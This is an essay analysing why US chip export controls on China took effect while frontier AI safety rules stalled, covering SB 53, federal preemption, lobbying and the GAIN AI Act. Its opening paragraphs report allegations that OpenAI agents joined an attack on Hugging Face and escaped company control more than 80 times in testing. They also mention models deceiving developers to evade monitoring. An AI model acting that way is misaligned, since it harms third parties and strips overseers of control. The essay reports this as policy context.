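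On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

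*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on the allegations.

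The incident exposes a gap in SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hack that injured nobody could easily fall outside both definitions, and so could most of the 80 losses of control. Ziosi's list of things California still has to fix includes getting the government enough information on serious incidents.

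The older laws may also be more powerful. Unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. The same law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 may still support the case. Nuisance law lets a judge order a company to stop doing something dangerous. If Bonta wins such an order, the court will have imposed the kind of duty SB 1047 would have created, but only on one company and only after the harm occurred.

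### The attempts to bar state laws

While the states were passing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise, then abandoned it and proposed removing the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

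Supporters tried again that autumn to pass the provision, this time as part of the annual defence bill. In November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties objected, arguing that states needed to be free to use existing laws and write new ones (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out of the bill.

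President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and other agencies to look for ways to withhold broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. He also asked for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

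The 99–1 vote shows that senators were unwilling to take away the states' power to regulate AI without replacing it. Many of the objections were about children, artists and consumers, whom the bar on state rules would also have affected, so the vote is not evidence that 99 senators wanted safety rules for frontier models.

### Federal proposals in 2026

The leading proposals in 2026 would give Washington some oversight of frontier developers in exchange for the states giving up some of theirs. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections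 for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Senate's version went further both in regulating developers and in limiting state regulation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters account of talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked a release it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. In mid-September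 the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would test the models.

That power to block a release would be the closest American equivalent of a chip licence for AI models, but the differences are still large. An exporter has to get permission first, whereas a developer could apparently release a model unless the government stepped in. The Senate draft also offered developers an appeal to a judge, which the 2018 act mostly denies to exporters.

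An early draft of the White House's June order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the president scrapped that version in May. The order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days. It does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted, whereas Biden's order did. Officials settled the details of the scheme in August but had not made them public in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

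By then some developers were asking for more. In June, OpenAI called for a binding national framework, with compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release and independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. President Trump played down the need for new guardrails in September, then signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the heads of the largest companies at the end of the month. The companies agreed to keep internal controls on their models and to have outside auditors check them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for breaking it and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

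A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, though. Bonta's case is based partly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. If that argument succeeds, a company that breaks a signed public commitment to control its models could face a similar claim, even though the commitment itself has no penalty.

In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. President Trump could still veto a standard he disliked.

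Frontier safety rules have stalled mainly in the United States. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American companies that offer their models in Europe have to comply, so they can have a legal duty to reduce risk under EU law that they don't have under US federal law.

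### Whether safety rules only arrived later and lighter

One could object that state legislation never really stalled. California had a frontier law in force 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, and New York and Illinois have enacted their own. BIS also started the chip controls with a badly chosen threshold and improved them with experience. On this view, the states are about where BIS was in 2022. Ziosi says SB 53 should not be the final chapter.

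The objection is right about disclosure. Before 2026, no state required developers to publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents. A regulator that wants to set standards later will need that information.

It is much less convincing about limits on the models themselves. "Lighter" is the wrong word for what happened to the duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model, because that duty was dropped rather than reduced. Newsom vetoed it in California, and New York removed it from a bill that had already passed. At the federal level, compulsory testing became voluntary.

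The states also cannot tighten their rules as easily as BIS, which corrected its 2022 threshold by regulation in just over a year. California's legislature would have to pass a new bill to raise SB 53's penalties or restore the ban on dangerous releases, and the governor would have to sign it. Congress could meanwhile freeze or override the state laws, as both main federal drafts of 2026 proposed. The Senate draft would have replaced them with stronger rules. If the new Congress revives that draft and the president signs it, frontier safety rules can be called stalled only for the years up to 2026.

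## Was rivalry with China the reason for the controls?

People usually point to rivalry with China to explain why the government bound chip sellers while frontier safety bills lost their strongest duties. As an argument, the explanation has three steps:

- Officials thought that leadership in AI would be decisive in the competition with China.
- They thought that chips were the best means of protecting that leadership.
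- They therefore accepted costs to American companies that they would not have accepted for another purpose.

Speeches, rules and interviews are fairly good evidence of what officials believed about AI and chips, but much weaker evidence of what controls they would have accepted for a purpose other than rivalry with China.

### Whether officials thought AI would be decisive

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) called for as large a lead as possible in "advanced logic and memory chips". Sullivan named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most over the next decade, and listed AI as one item under computing. He also said the sanctions on Russia, whose army was using chips from dishwashers, had shown that export controls could harm an adversary. He did not name China in that passage, but he almost certainly meant it when he referred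 to a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership".

The speech is strong evidence of technological rivalry and weaker evidence that officials thought AI in particular would be decisive. The evidence on AI comes mostly from officials' later accounts. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the National Security Council, described their thinking in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that in 2021 and 2022 they worked on the theory that "scaling laws" would hold, meaning that models would keep improving predictably as developers used more compute. Some of his colleagues were certain of this, while he thought it a strong possibility. They all expected the controls to be worthwhile either way.

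Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, agreed in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the policy made sense without assuming that anyone would build human-level AI. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, made a military case for the controls in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He expected AI to drive future military operations and compared access to the best chips to having better radar. So "decisive" is a little too strong, because officials needed to believe only that AI would probably matter a great deal to national power.

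These interviews date from 2025 and 2026, when people had reason to say they had foreseen the importance of AI. But Buchanan had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. In 2021 a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security recommended export controls on China, according to The Wire China. McGuire had led research at the commission. Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra had made similar proposals at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. All three joined the Biden administration, as did McGuire.

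Leaders of both parties still talk this way. On 3 December 2026, Republican Senator Tim Scott said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive of putting national security at risk for profit. Their statements help explain why the controls have lasted, but are poor evidence of why other people adopted them in 2022.

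### Why they chose chips

Chhabra was the National Security Council's senior director for technology. A week before the controls, in a conversation published as Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he explained how officials chose what to restrict. They saw no point in restricting something that China could quickly copy or buy from a company in another country. Chipmaking tools were extremely hard to copy, and with allied help the United States could stop other suppliers from selling them to China.

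Officials had also seen how much damage a chip ban could do. In April 2018 BIS barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American goods for seven years because ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The company depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump relented after an appeal from Xi Jinping and let ZTE pay a $1 billion penalty to have the ban lifted, which showed how readily a president might trade such a ban away.

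The first attempt against Huawei went less well. BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2019, but suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the episode was "a humbling experience". The foreign direct product rule of 2020 closed much of that gap by cutting Huawei off from TSMC. McGuire said his team applied the same logic to a whole country instead of one company. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan also credited the first Trump administration with pioneering this kind of restriction when it kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

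These precedents are better evidence that rivalry with China helped motivate the controls than that concern about AI did. Washington restricted ZTE because it had broken sanctions, and Huawei because officials wanted to stop it from spreading its 5G network equipment around the world. Both restrictions came before most officials saw frontier AI as a major concern. A small group who cared about AI then decided what the next restrictions should cover.

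### How much cost they accepted

Estevez said BIS worked through a checklist before each major control. The agency asked what the control was for, whether it would work, whether BIS could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether allies had to join and how the adversary might retaliate. Buchanan thought it right that a policy affecting a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars should have to pass a long internal review. Officials therefore weighed the drawbacks of the controls.

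On several occasions, US officials gave priority to keeping the lead over China. They acted in October 2022 without waiting for the Netherlands and Japan, despite the risk to American toolmakers. In 2023, according to The Wire China, the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly as good as the A800, but the White House and the other three departments involved refused. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had given them too little notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and tools.

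But the costs were smaller than the argument suggests. President Biden had asked for a narrow policy, telling his staff to "use a scalpel". Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though it fell from 21 to 13 per cent of the company's total. Estevez also expected American companies to lose much of the Chinese market eventually, because China had long planned to make its own chips and then push foreign suppliers out. That gave him less reason to worry about a rule that ended their sales early.

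Russia offers a partial comparison for judging whether officials would have accepted such costs for another purpose. The Wire China reported that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning for China. Two months later, the United States applied a foreign direct product rule to Russia. Officials thus considered a war reason enough to use the same tool, although Russia was a far smaller market.

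Appeals to rivalry with China did little to win support in Congress for most of Biden's domestic and economic proposals, according to a Carnegie Endowment study (2026) that draws on interviews with officials. The exception was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing. Otherwise, one White House official said, such appeals "didn't tend to move people that much". The chip controls did not need a vote in Congress, so they depended on a smaller group of people, who were persuaded by the argument about China.

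### Other motives

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military reasons for the rules. In 2022 it wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. A year later it added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve such weapons and surveillance systems.

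Chhabra, by then head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, gave a different emphasis in a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said language models had been "a big focus", but nuclear modelling was the easiest reason for people to understand. China did use chips for that, though not in numbers that the controls would much affect. Buchanan insists that everything in the official justification was true. Both accounts can be right, but anyone reading only the 2022 rule would have misjudged which uses its designers cared about most.

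Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, went further, calling the military rationale "a nice lie" and saying the real aim was economic competition. Ball joined the government long after 2022, so this is his interpretation of other people's motives. The controls covered ordinary Chinese companies, which fits his view but also fits Chhabra's view that China's armed forces could obtain whatever the country's technology companies had. It is impossible to tell from the documents whether the motive was military or economic, and officials may not have separated the two.

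Human rights were a stated motive, mentioned in both the rule and the policy for reviewing licences, but probably a secondary one. Most camera surveillance does not need chips as powerful as the A100, and in October 2022 BIS restricted sales of such chips to China but not to most other repressive governments.

Protecting American industry is a poor explanation for the 2022 controls. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA hired a Washington lobbyist and argued that the restrictions were making it harder for them to compete with foreign rivals, and Nvidia says the controls "enriched Huawei". The supply conditions that BIS attached to H200 sales in 2026 are better evidence of a wish to help American companies. A desire for government revenue can explain only decisions since August 2025, when the government first asked for a share of sales.

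Bargaining also became a documented motive in 2025. Before the change of president, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) noted that access to chips might serve as leverage in deals with Beijing. In May 2025 Washington restricted exports of chip-design software in retaliation for China's limits on rare earths, and it lifted the restrictions in July after China resumed some sales. Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement at BIS under Biden, pointed out that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage.

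Some of the people behind the controls were also concerned about advanced AI itself. CSET began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Jason Matheny, its first director and later a White House official, had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach*, Sullivan lists existential danger as one of four kinds of AI risk. These facts don't show that concern about AI led to the controls.

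Biden's 2023 order required only reports from American AI developers. If fear of advanced AI had been the main motive for the chip controls, people with that fear would have had good reason to press for limits on those developers too. Concern about AI and rivalry with China can also reinforce each other, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason to keep a rival from getting it first. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that critics of H200 sales were relying on this expectation. Its own claim that AI progress had plateaued has since proved wrong.

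Rivalry with China was very probably the main reason for the 2022 controls. The officials who designed them said so before and after, and the other motives either fit the rules badly or came later.

### What the timing of changes can show

If rivalry drives the controls, we might expect them to tighten when relations worsen and loosen when relations improve, and to some extent they have. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and almost 200 military flights near the island. BIS sent Nvidia its private notice about licences that month, and a former official told The Wire China that the crisis had created an "enabling environment". BIS loosened several controls during the trade truce of 2025 and tightened others in November 2026, after the Nvidia scandal.

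The 2022 case also shows the limits of this test. Biden had approved the controls by early that year, months before the Taiwan crisis, and officials were already in a hurry because Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100. Relations with China may have affected only the timing of the controls. The same may be true of November 2026, because work on a new rule had begun earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave national security as its reason for the remote access rule and did not mention the scandal. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) saw the scandal as an opportunity for people who already wanted tighter controls.

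The loosening of 2025 is harder to interpret. It suggests that the new administration cared less about having the largest possible lead in computing power, but the administration may have had a different theory of how to win the rivalry. Its AI plan aimed to make American chips and models the "gold standard" for the world, and Phenomenal World (2025) describes the relaxed controls as a sign of such a change. Lost expertise may also have contributed to the loosening, since the White House closed the directorate that had designed the controls and BIS lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences.

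The timing therefore suggests that events involving China affect how strict the controls are. It cannot show that the United States would have had no chip controls without the rivalry, because the rivalry has been present throughout.

### The race argument against rules at home

People who opposed rules for American AI companies were using the same rivalry as a reason to leave them alone.

| Date | Who | What they opposed | Argument |
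|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Slowing AI because of its risks | The greatest risk is that China wins global dominance in AI |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | California's SB 1047 | AI affects national security and competitiveness, so rules for frontier models should be federal |
| February 2025 | Vice-President JD Vance | Excessive regulation of AI | Hand-wringing about safety will not win the AI future |
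| May 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz | European-style rules for developers | America will beat China by innovating faster |
| May 2025 | David Sacks, the president's AI adviser | The AI diffusion rule | The rule must go if America is to win the AI race |
| December 2025 | President Trump | State AI laws | To win a race with adversaries, companies must be free of cumbersome regulation |

These people had different goals. OpenAI argued for federal rules over state ones, while Andreessen wanted American companies to build AI as fast as they could. The argument also didn't always persuade lawmakers, and the Senate rejected a proposal to bar state AI laws.

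Some people cited rivalry with China as a reason both for less AI regulation at home and for export controls. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for continued limits on China's access to chips, presenting both as ways to keep American AI ahead. The Trump administration's plan that July, *Winning the Race*, called for less regulation of AI developers and for new controls on the components of chipmaking tools.

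### Whether the two positions are consistent

Support for export controls and opposition to domestic rules that slow American AI developers share the premise that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. Export controls can extend the American lead by slowing China, while such domestic rules shorten it. Someone who cares only about the lead can therefore hold both positions without contradiction.

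The combination is harder to defend once the sizes of these effects are considered. In the 2026 podcast, McGuire's host put the American lead at three to six months, and McGuire said that China could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months by putting its models to use faster. If safety testing delayed every American model by one month, it would use up a sixth of a six-month lead but only an eighteenth of an 18-month one. The better the export controls work, the less a delay for testing matters. A politician who says that the controls are working has to explain why developers still cannot spare a month.

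Opponents of safety rules say that burdens on American firms help China, and Nvidia says the same about export controls, which reduce the revenue it can spend on research. A supporter of the controls can answer that they hurt China more than they hurt Nvidia, but a safety rule that binds only American developers doesn't hurt China at all. Still, this objection applies only to rules that cause real delay. Reporting an accident takes little time, and a duty to protect model weights from theft would help preserve the American lead.

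The argument also leaves out the harm that American models might cause. Someone who takes that danger seriously could accept a shorter lead in return for safer systems and still want to keep chips from China. Warren treated domestic regulation and chip exports as separate questions in December 2026. She wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home, and said that whatever Americans thought about regulation, none wanted China's military to use American AI against them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 while arguing for strong chip controls.

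If each country could check that the other was complying, an agreement that slowed both equally would leave the lead unchanged, so the race would be no reason to reject it. Biden and Xi took a small step in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition has impeded a wider international framework for AI safety.

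## Why chip controls passed where frontier safety rules stalled

The chip controls and the strongest frontier safety proposals are both meant to make everyone else safer by imposing costs on a few rich companies. Standard theories of lobbying predict that such rules usually fail. SB 1047 and the other strong safety proposals did fail, but BIS imposed the chip controls on Nvidia in 2022 and tightened them in 2023.

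The economist Mancur Olson explained the reasoning behind the prediction in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a chip rule costs Nvidia $5 billion a year and gives Americans extra security worth $10 billion. The benefit is about $29 for each of 340 million people. Nobody would hire a lobbyist to protect $29, especially when they get the benefit whether or not they help win it. Nvidia could reasonably spend tens of millions of dollars to stop the rule, even though the country would be worse off without it.

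In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Rules like these put costs on a few and spread benefits across many. He called their politics "entrepreneurial" because somebody has to act for a public that will not organise itself. American car safety and clean air laws passed this way, with help from scandals and determined campaigners. Wilson's theory allows for such rules to succeed, but it doesn't explain why the chip controls took effect and SB 1047 did not.

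### What Nvidia lost and what it spent

| Year | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 26% | None reportable |
| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21% | Began again in December |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% | About $0.6 million, including December 2022 |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $0.64 million |
| 2025 | $19.7 billion | 9% | $4.95 million |
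| 2026, first half | | | $2.54 million |

Each revenue figure covers Nvidia's financial year, which ends the following January. The figures up to 2024 come from the company's annual reports. The 2025 figure, from The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), is not strictly comparable because Nvidia had begun to count sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. The lobbying figures for 2023 to 2025 are based on Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The 2021 lobbying figure comes from the company profile *NVIDIA Corp*, which quotes Nvidia's own disclosure.

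By February 2025, Nvidia's Chinese sales had more than doubled in dollars since the controls began, but had halved as a share of its revenue. Nvidia had kept selling chips that fell below the thresholds while demand for AI chips grew everywhere. Fortune (2025) reported Jensen Huang's statement that month that Chinese sales had halved, which is true only of their share of revenue.

The controls still cost Nvidia a good deal. In August 2022 it told investors that the new licence requirement put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. By early 2025 it had received no licences to ship restricted products to China, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its annual report. The largest loss came that April, when the government restricted the H20. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The resulting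 $4.5 billion charge equalled about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, but that revenue was still 69 per cent higher than a year before.

These figures partly resolve the puzzle, because Olson's theory is about losers who organise, and in 2022 Nvidia had barely begun to. It learned of the licence requirement from a private letter a few weeks before the rule, which left little time to fight. But the American toolmakers had hired a lobbyist and still lost, so a lack of lobbying can't fully explain the outcome.

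Nvidia's lobbying spending rose almost eightfold in 2025, and that year the company got much of what it wanted, including the end of the diffusion rule, licences for the H20 and permission to sell the H200. Olson's theory fits 2025 much better than 2022. But the increase coincided with a new president, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved.

Lobbying spending is also a poor measure of Nvidia's influence. In 2025 Nvidia spent about 25 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of its Chinese revenue, and Meta's total lobbying spending was five times Nvidia's. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.97 million and Nvidia $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). But Huang had access that lobbying totals don't measure. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, points out that he sits on the president's council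 of science advisers. President Trump telephoned him twice while Huang was briefly away from Nvidia in November 2026, according to Mollman and Feldman.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) gave a larger estimate of the lobbying, nearly $10.5 million. It reported that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, helped direct the effort, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association. The estimate needs some caution because Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace $3.7 million of it.

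### Authority that needed no new law

Opponents can stop a bill at many points, whereas an agency that already has the power to act needs only a few officials to agree. If opponents have a 30 per cent chance of stopping a proposal at each stage, a bill that has to get through two committees, two chambers and the president has a 17 per cent chance of becoming law (0.7⁵). A rule that needs only the agency and the White House has a 49 per cent chance (0.7²).

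BIS could issue chip rules without new legislation because the Export Control Reform Act already gave it the authority. SB 1047's sponsors had to pass a new law, and California's governor vetoed the bill after the legislature approved it. Existing authority also put the burden of persuasion on opponents, since a published control stayed in place unless Nvidia could get the government to change it.

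BIS's unfinished reporting rule is the best evidence that authority was not enough to get a rule completed. The agency had a presidential order, a legal basis and a complete draft, and the rule required much less than the chip controls do. BIS completed several chip rules in the same months. The most obvious difference is that the reporting rule applied to American AI developers.

The comparison is imperfect because the rules differed in other ways. The White House was already requiring some reports, so a permanent reporting rule was less urgent. That rule was ordered by an executive order, which the next president could revoke, whereas the chip rules rested on an act of Congress. Officials running out of time may also have put the China rules first, which would itself support the idea that having an adversary helps rules pass.

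### A foreign adversary as the target

Much of the burden of a rule aimed at China falls on people who cannot vote in the United States. An American company that opposes such a rule also has to defend selling to a rival. Opponents of a safety rule have an easier task because they can say it helps China.

Agreement between the parties is good evidence for this explanation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants much stricter regulation of large companies than most Republicans do, backs all three chip bills that Republicans proposed for the 2026 defence bill (Faisal). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the December hearing by saying, "Nothing is more important than national security" (Hendrix).

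BIS issued the diffusion rule under the same authority as its earlier controls, but after the change of president the limits on friendly countries ended while the requirements for China remained.

The H200 decision is the hardest case for this explanation. The administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China even though China was still the adversary, BIS had the same powers, and the H200 was far more capable than the H20. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, argued that selling more American chips would strengthen American technological leadership. Rivalry can therefore support either restricting or allowing sales, depending on whether officials think China gains more from the chips than the United States gains from selling them.

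### How the firms divided

Nearly all the direct costs of the chip controls fell on companies that make chips and chipmaking tools, and American AI developers could gain from the controls. A strict safety rule would have put its costs on those developers and their investors.

The technology industry was divided over chip controls. Nvidia, AMD and the toolmakers opposed controls that would cost them sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued for limits on China's access to chips. At about the same time, OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Less typically, Anthropic also supported SB 53, a safety rule that would bind Anthropic itself.

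The cloud companies' positions depended more on whose business a rule would restrict. Microsoft criticised the diffusion rule, which limited how many chips it could install abroad. Later in 2025 it supported a bill that would have restricted Nvidia's sales to China and made Microsoft's foreign projects easier.

But the support of developers and cloud companies can't explain how the controls began. ChatGPT appeared almost eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and before then few people in Washington thought of AI developers as a powerful lobby. The officials who wrote the rule had argued for such controls since their time in think tanks. They resemble Wilson's entrepreneurs more than agents of companies that stood to gain.

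### The GAIN AI Act

Microsoft supported Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025), the bill would also have let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence. This gave cloud companies another reason to like it, because it could have helped them build data centres abroad.

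| Party | Position in late 2025 | Main stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Sales to China |
| Microsoft | For, publicly | First call on chips, easier exports to its own sites |
| Amazon's cloud unit | For, privately | Much the same |
| Anthropic | For | Supply of chips, China's access to them |
| Meta and Google | No position | Google both buys Nvidia's chips and designs its own |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | For | American access to scarce chips, national security |
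| White House | Against | Freedom to approve sales |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon privately supported the effort and that Meta and Google stayed silent, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ammon News, *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*).

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argued that chips were scarce. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, said that each advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use. Nvidia replied that it would not deprive American customers and dismissed the bill's ideas as "doomer science fiction", according to Gizmodo. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would cover even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The objection is reasonable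 when no American buyer wants the chip, since the bill would then delay a sale without increasing American supply.

Sacks pressed Senate Republicans to drop the measure. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that the administration feared it would undermine a strategy of flooding global markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. White House officials also told Banks that the bill would have little effect because the Commerce Department already regulated these exports. These seemingly inconsistent arguments fit together if officials expected the department to approve more sales, since the bill would have changed little while the department was refusing licences but much more once it wanted to grant them.

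The Senate included the bill in the defence bill it passed on 9 October 2025, but the House version omitted it, Brookings noted. Negotiators combining the two versions had to decide whether to keep it. In November the White House asked members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Huang visited Washington on 3 December, the week negotiators left the bill out. TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described the outcome as a defeat for Microsoft and Amazon as well as for critics of China. On 8 December the president announced the H200 sales.

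A year later Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN AI. Nvidia spent about $5 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, according to its filings. Its disclosure for the last quarter, reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, lists energy, quantum computing and workforce development as well as export controls and the defence bill, so only part of the money can have been spent fighting GAIN AI.

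The bill concerned a foreign adversary and a physical product, had rich American supporters, and spared AI developers. It still failed because it required new legislation and the White House opposed it. This is fairly strong evidence that BIS's existing authority was important to the chip controls. It also shows why a divided industry may not be enough to pass a bill, since Nvidia only had to help stop it at one stage, while the bill's supporters had to win at every stage.

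### A product that officials can count

A regulator can define AI chips by a number, such as total processing performance, and then deal with a handful of makers. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required a developer to judge whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and nobody knew how to measure that risk well.

The history of encryption gives this explanation some support. In the 1990s the United States used existing powers to require licences for exporting strong encryption software, citing national security. Software companies complained that they were losing business to foreign rivals, and people could copy the programs across borders at almost no cost. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that restricting a mathematician's source code violated his right to free speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government lifted most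 of the restrictions in January 2000. But the Soviet Union had recently collapsed and the United States had no rival comparable to China today, so the difference between software and hardware may not have been decisive.

Most of the failed safety proposals also used a countable quantity, which is a problem for this explanation. SB 1047 and the BIS reporting proposal both set compute thresholds, and a developer can estimate its compute from how many chips it used and for how long. The thresholds made the proposals easier to draft, but neither became law.

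Companies can also dispute whether a hardware rule is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. If he is right, the industry's public doubts were partly a bargaining position.

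### Deference on national security

Congress gives presidents more freedom over foreign policy than over domestic regulation, and US courts are reluctant to second-guess the government about foreign threats. The Export Control Reform Act also removes the usual ways of challenging a BIS rule. When BIS restricted the A100 and H100, Nvidia redesigned its chips instead of suing. A developer can more easily challenge a state safety law in court, for example by arguing that a duty to publish information compels speech.

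This deference helped BIS tighten the controls, but it helped later officials loosen them just as much. Congress could do little about the H20 and H200 decisions beyond protesting and drafting bills. Deference therefore explains why companies and legislators found it hard to reverse an administration's decisions, but it does little to explain why an administration chose to be strict.

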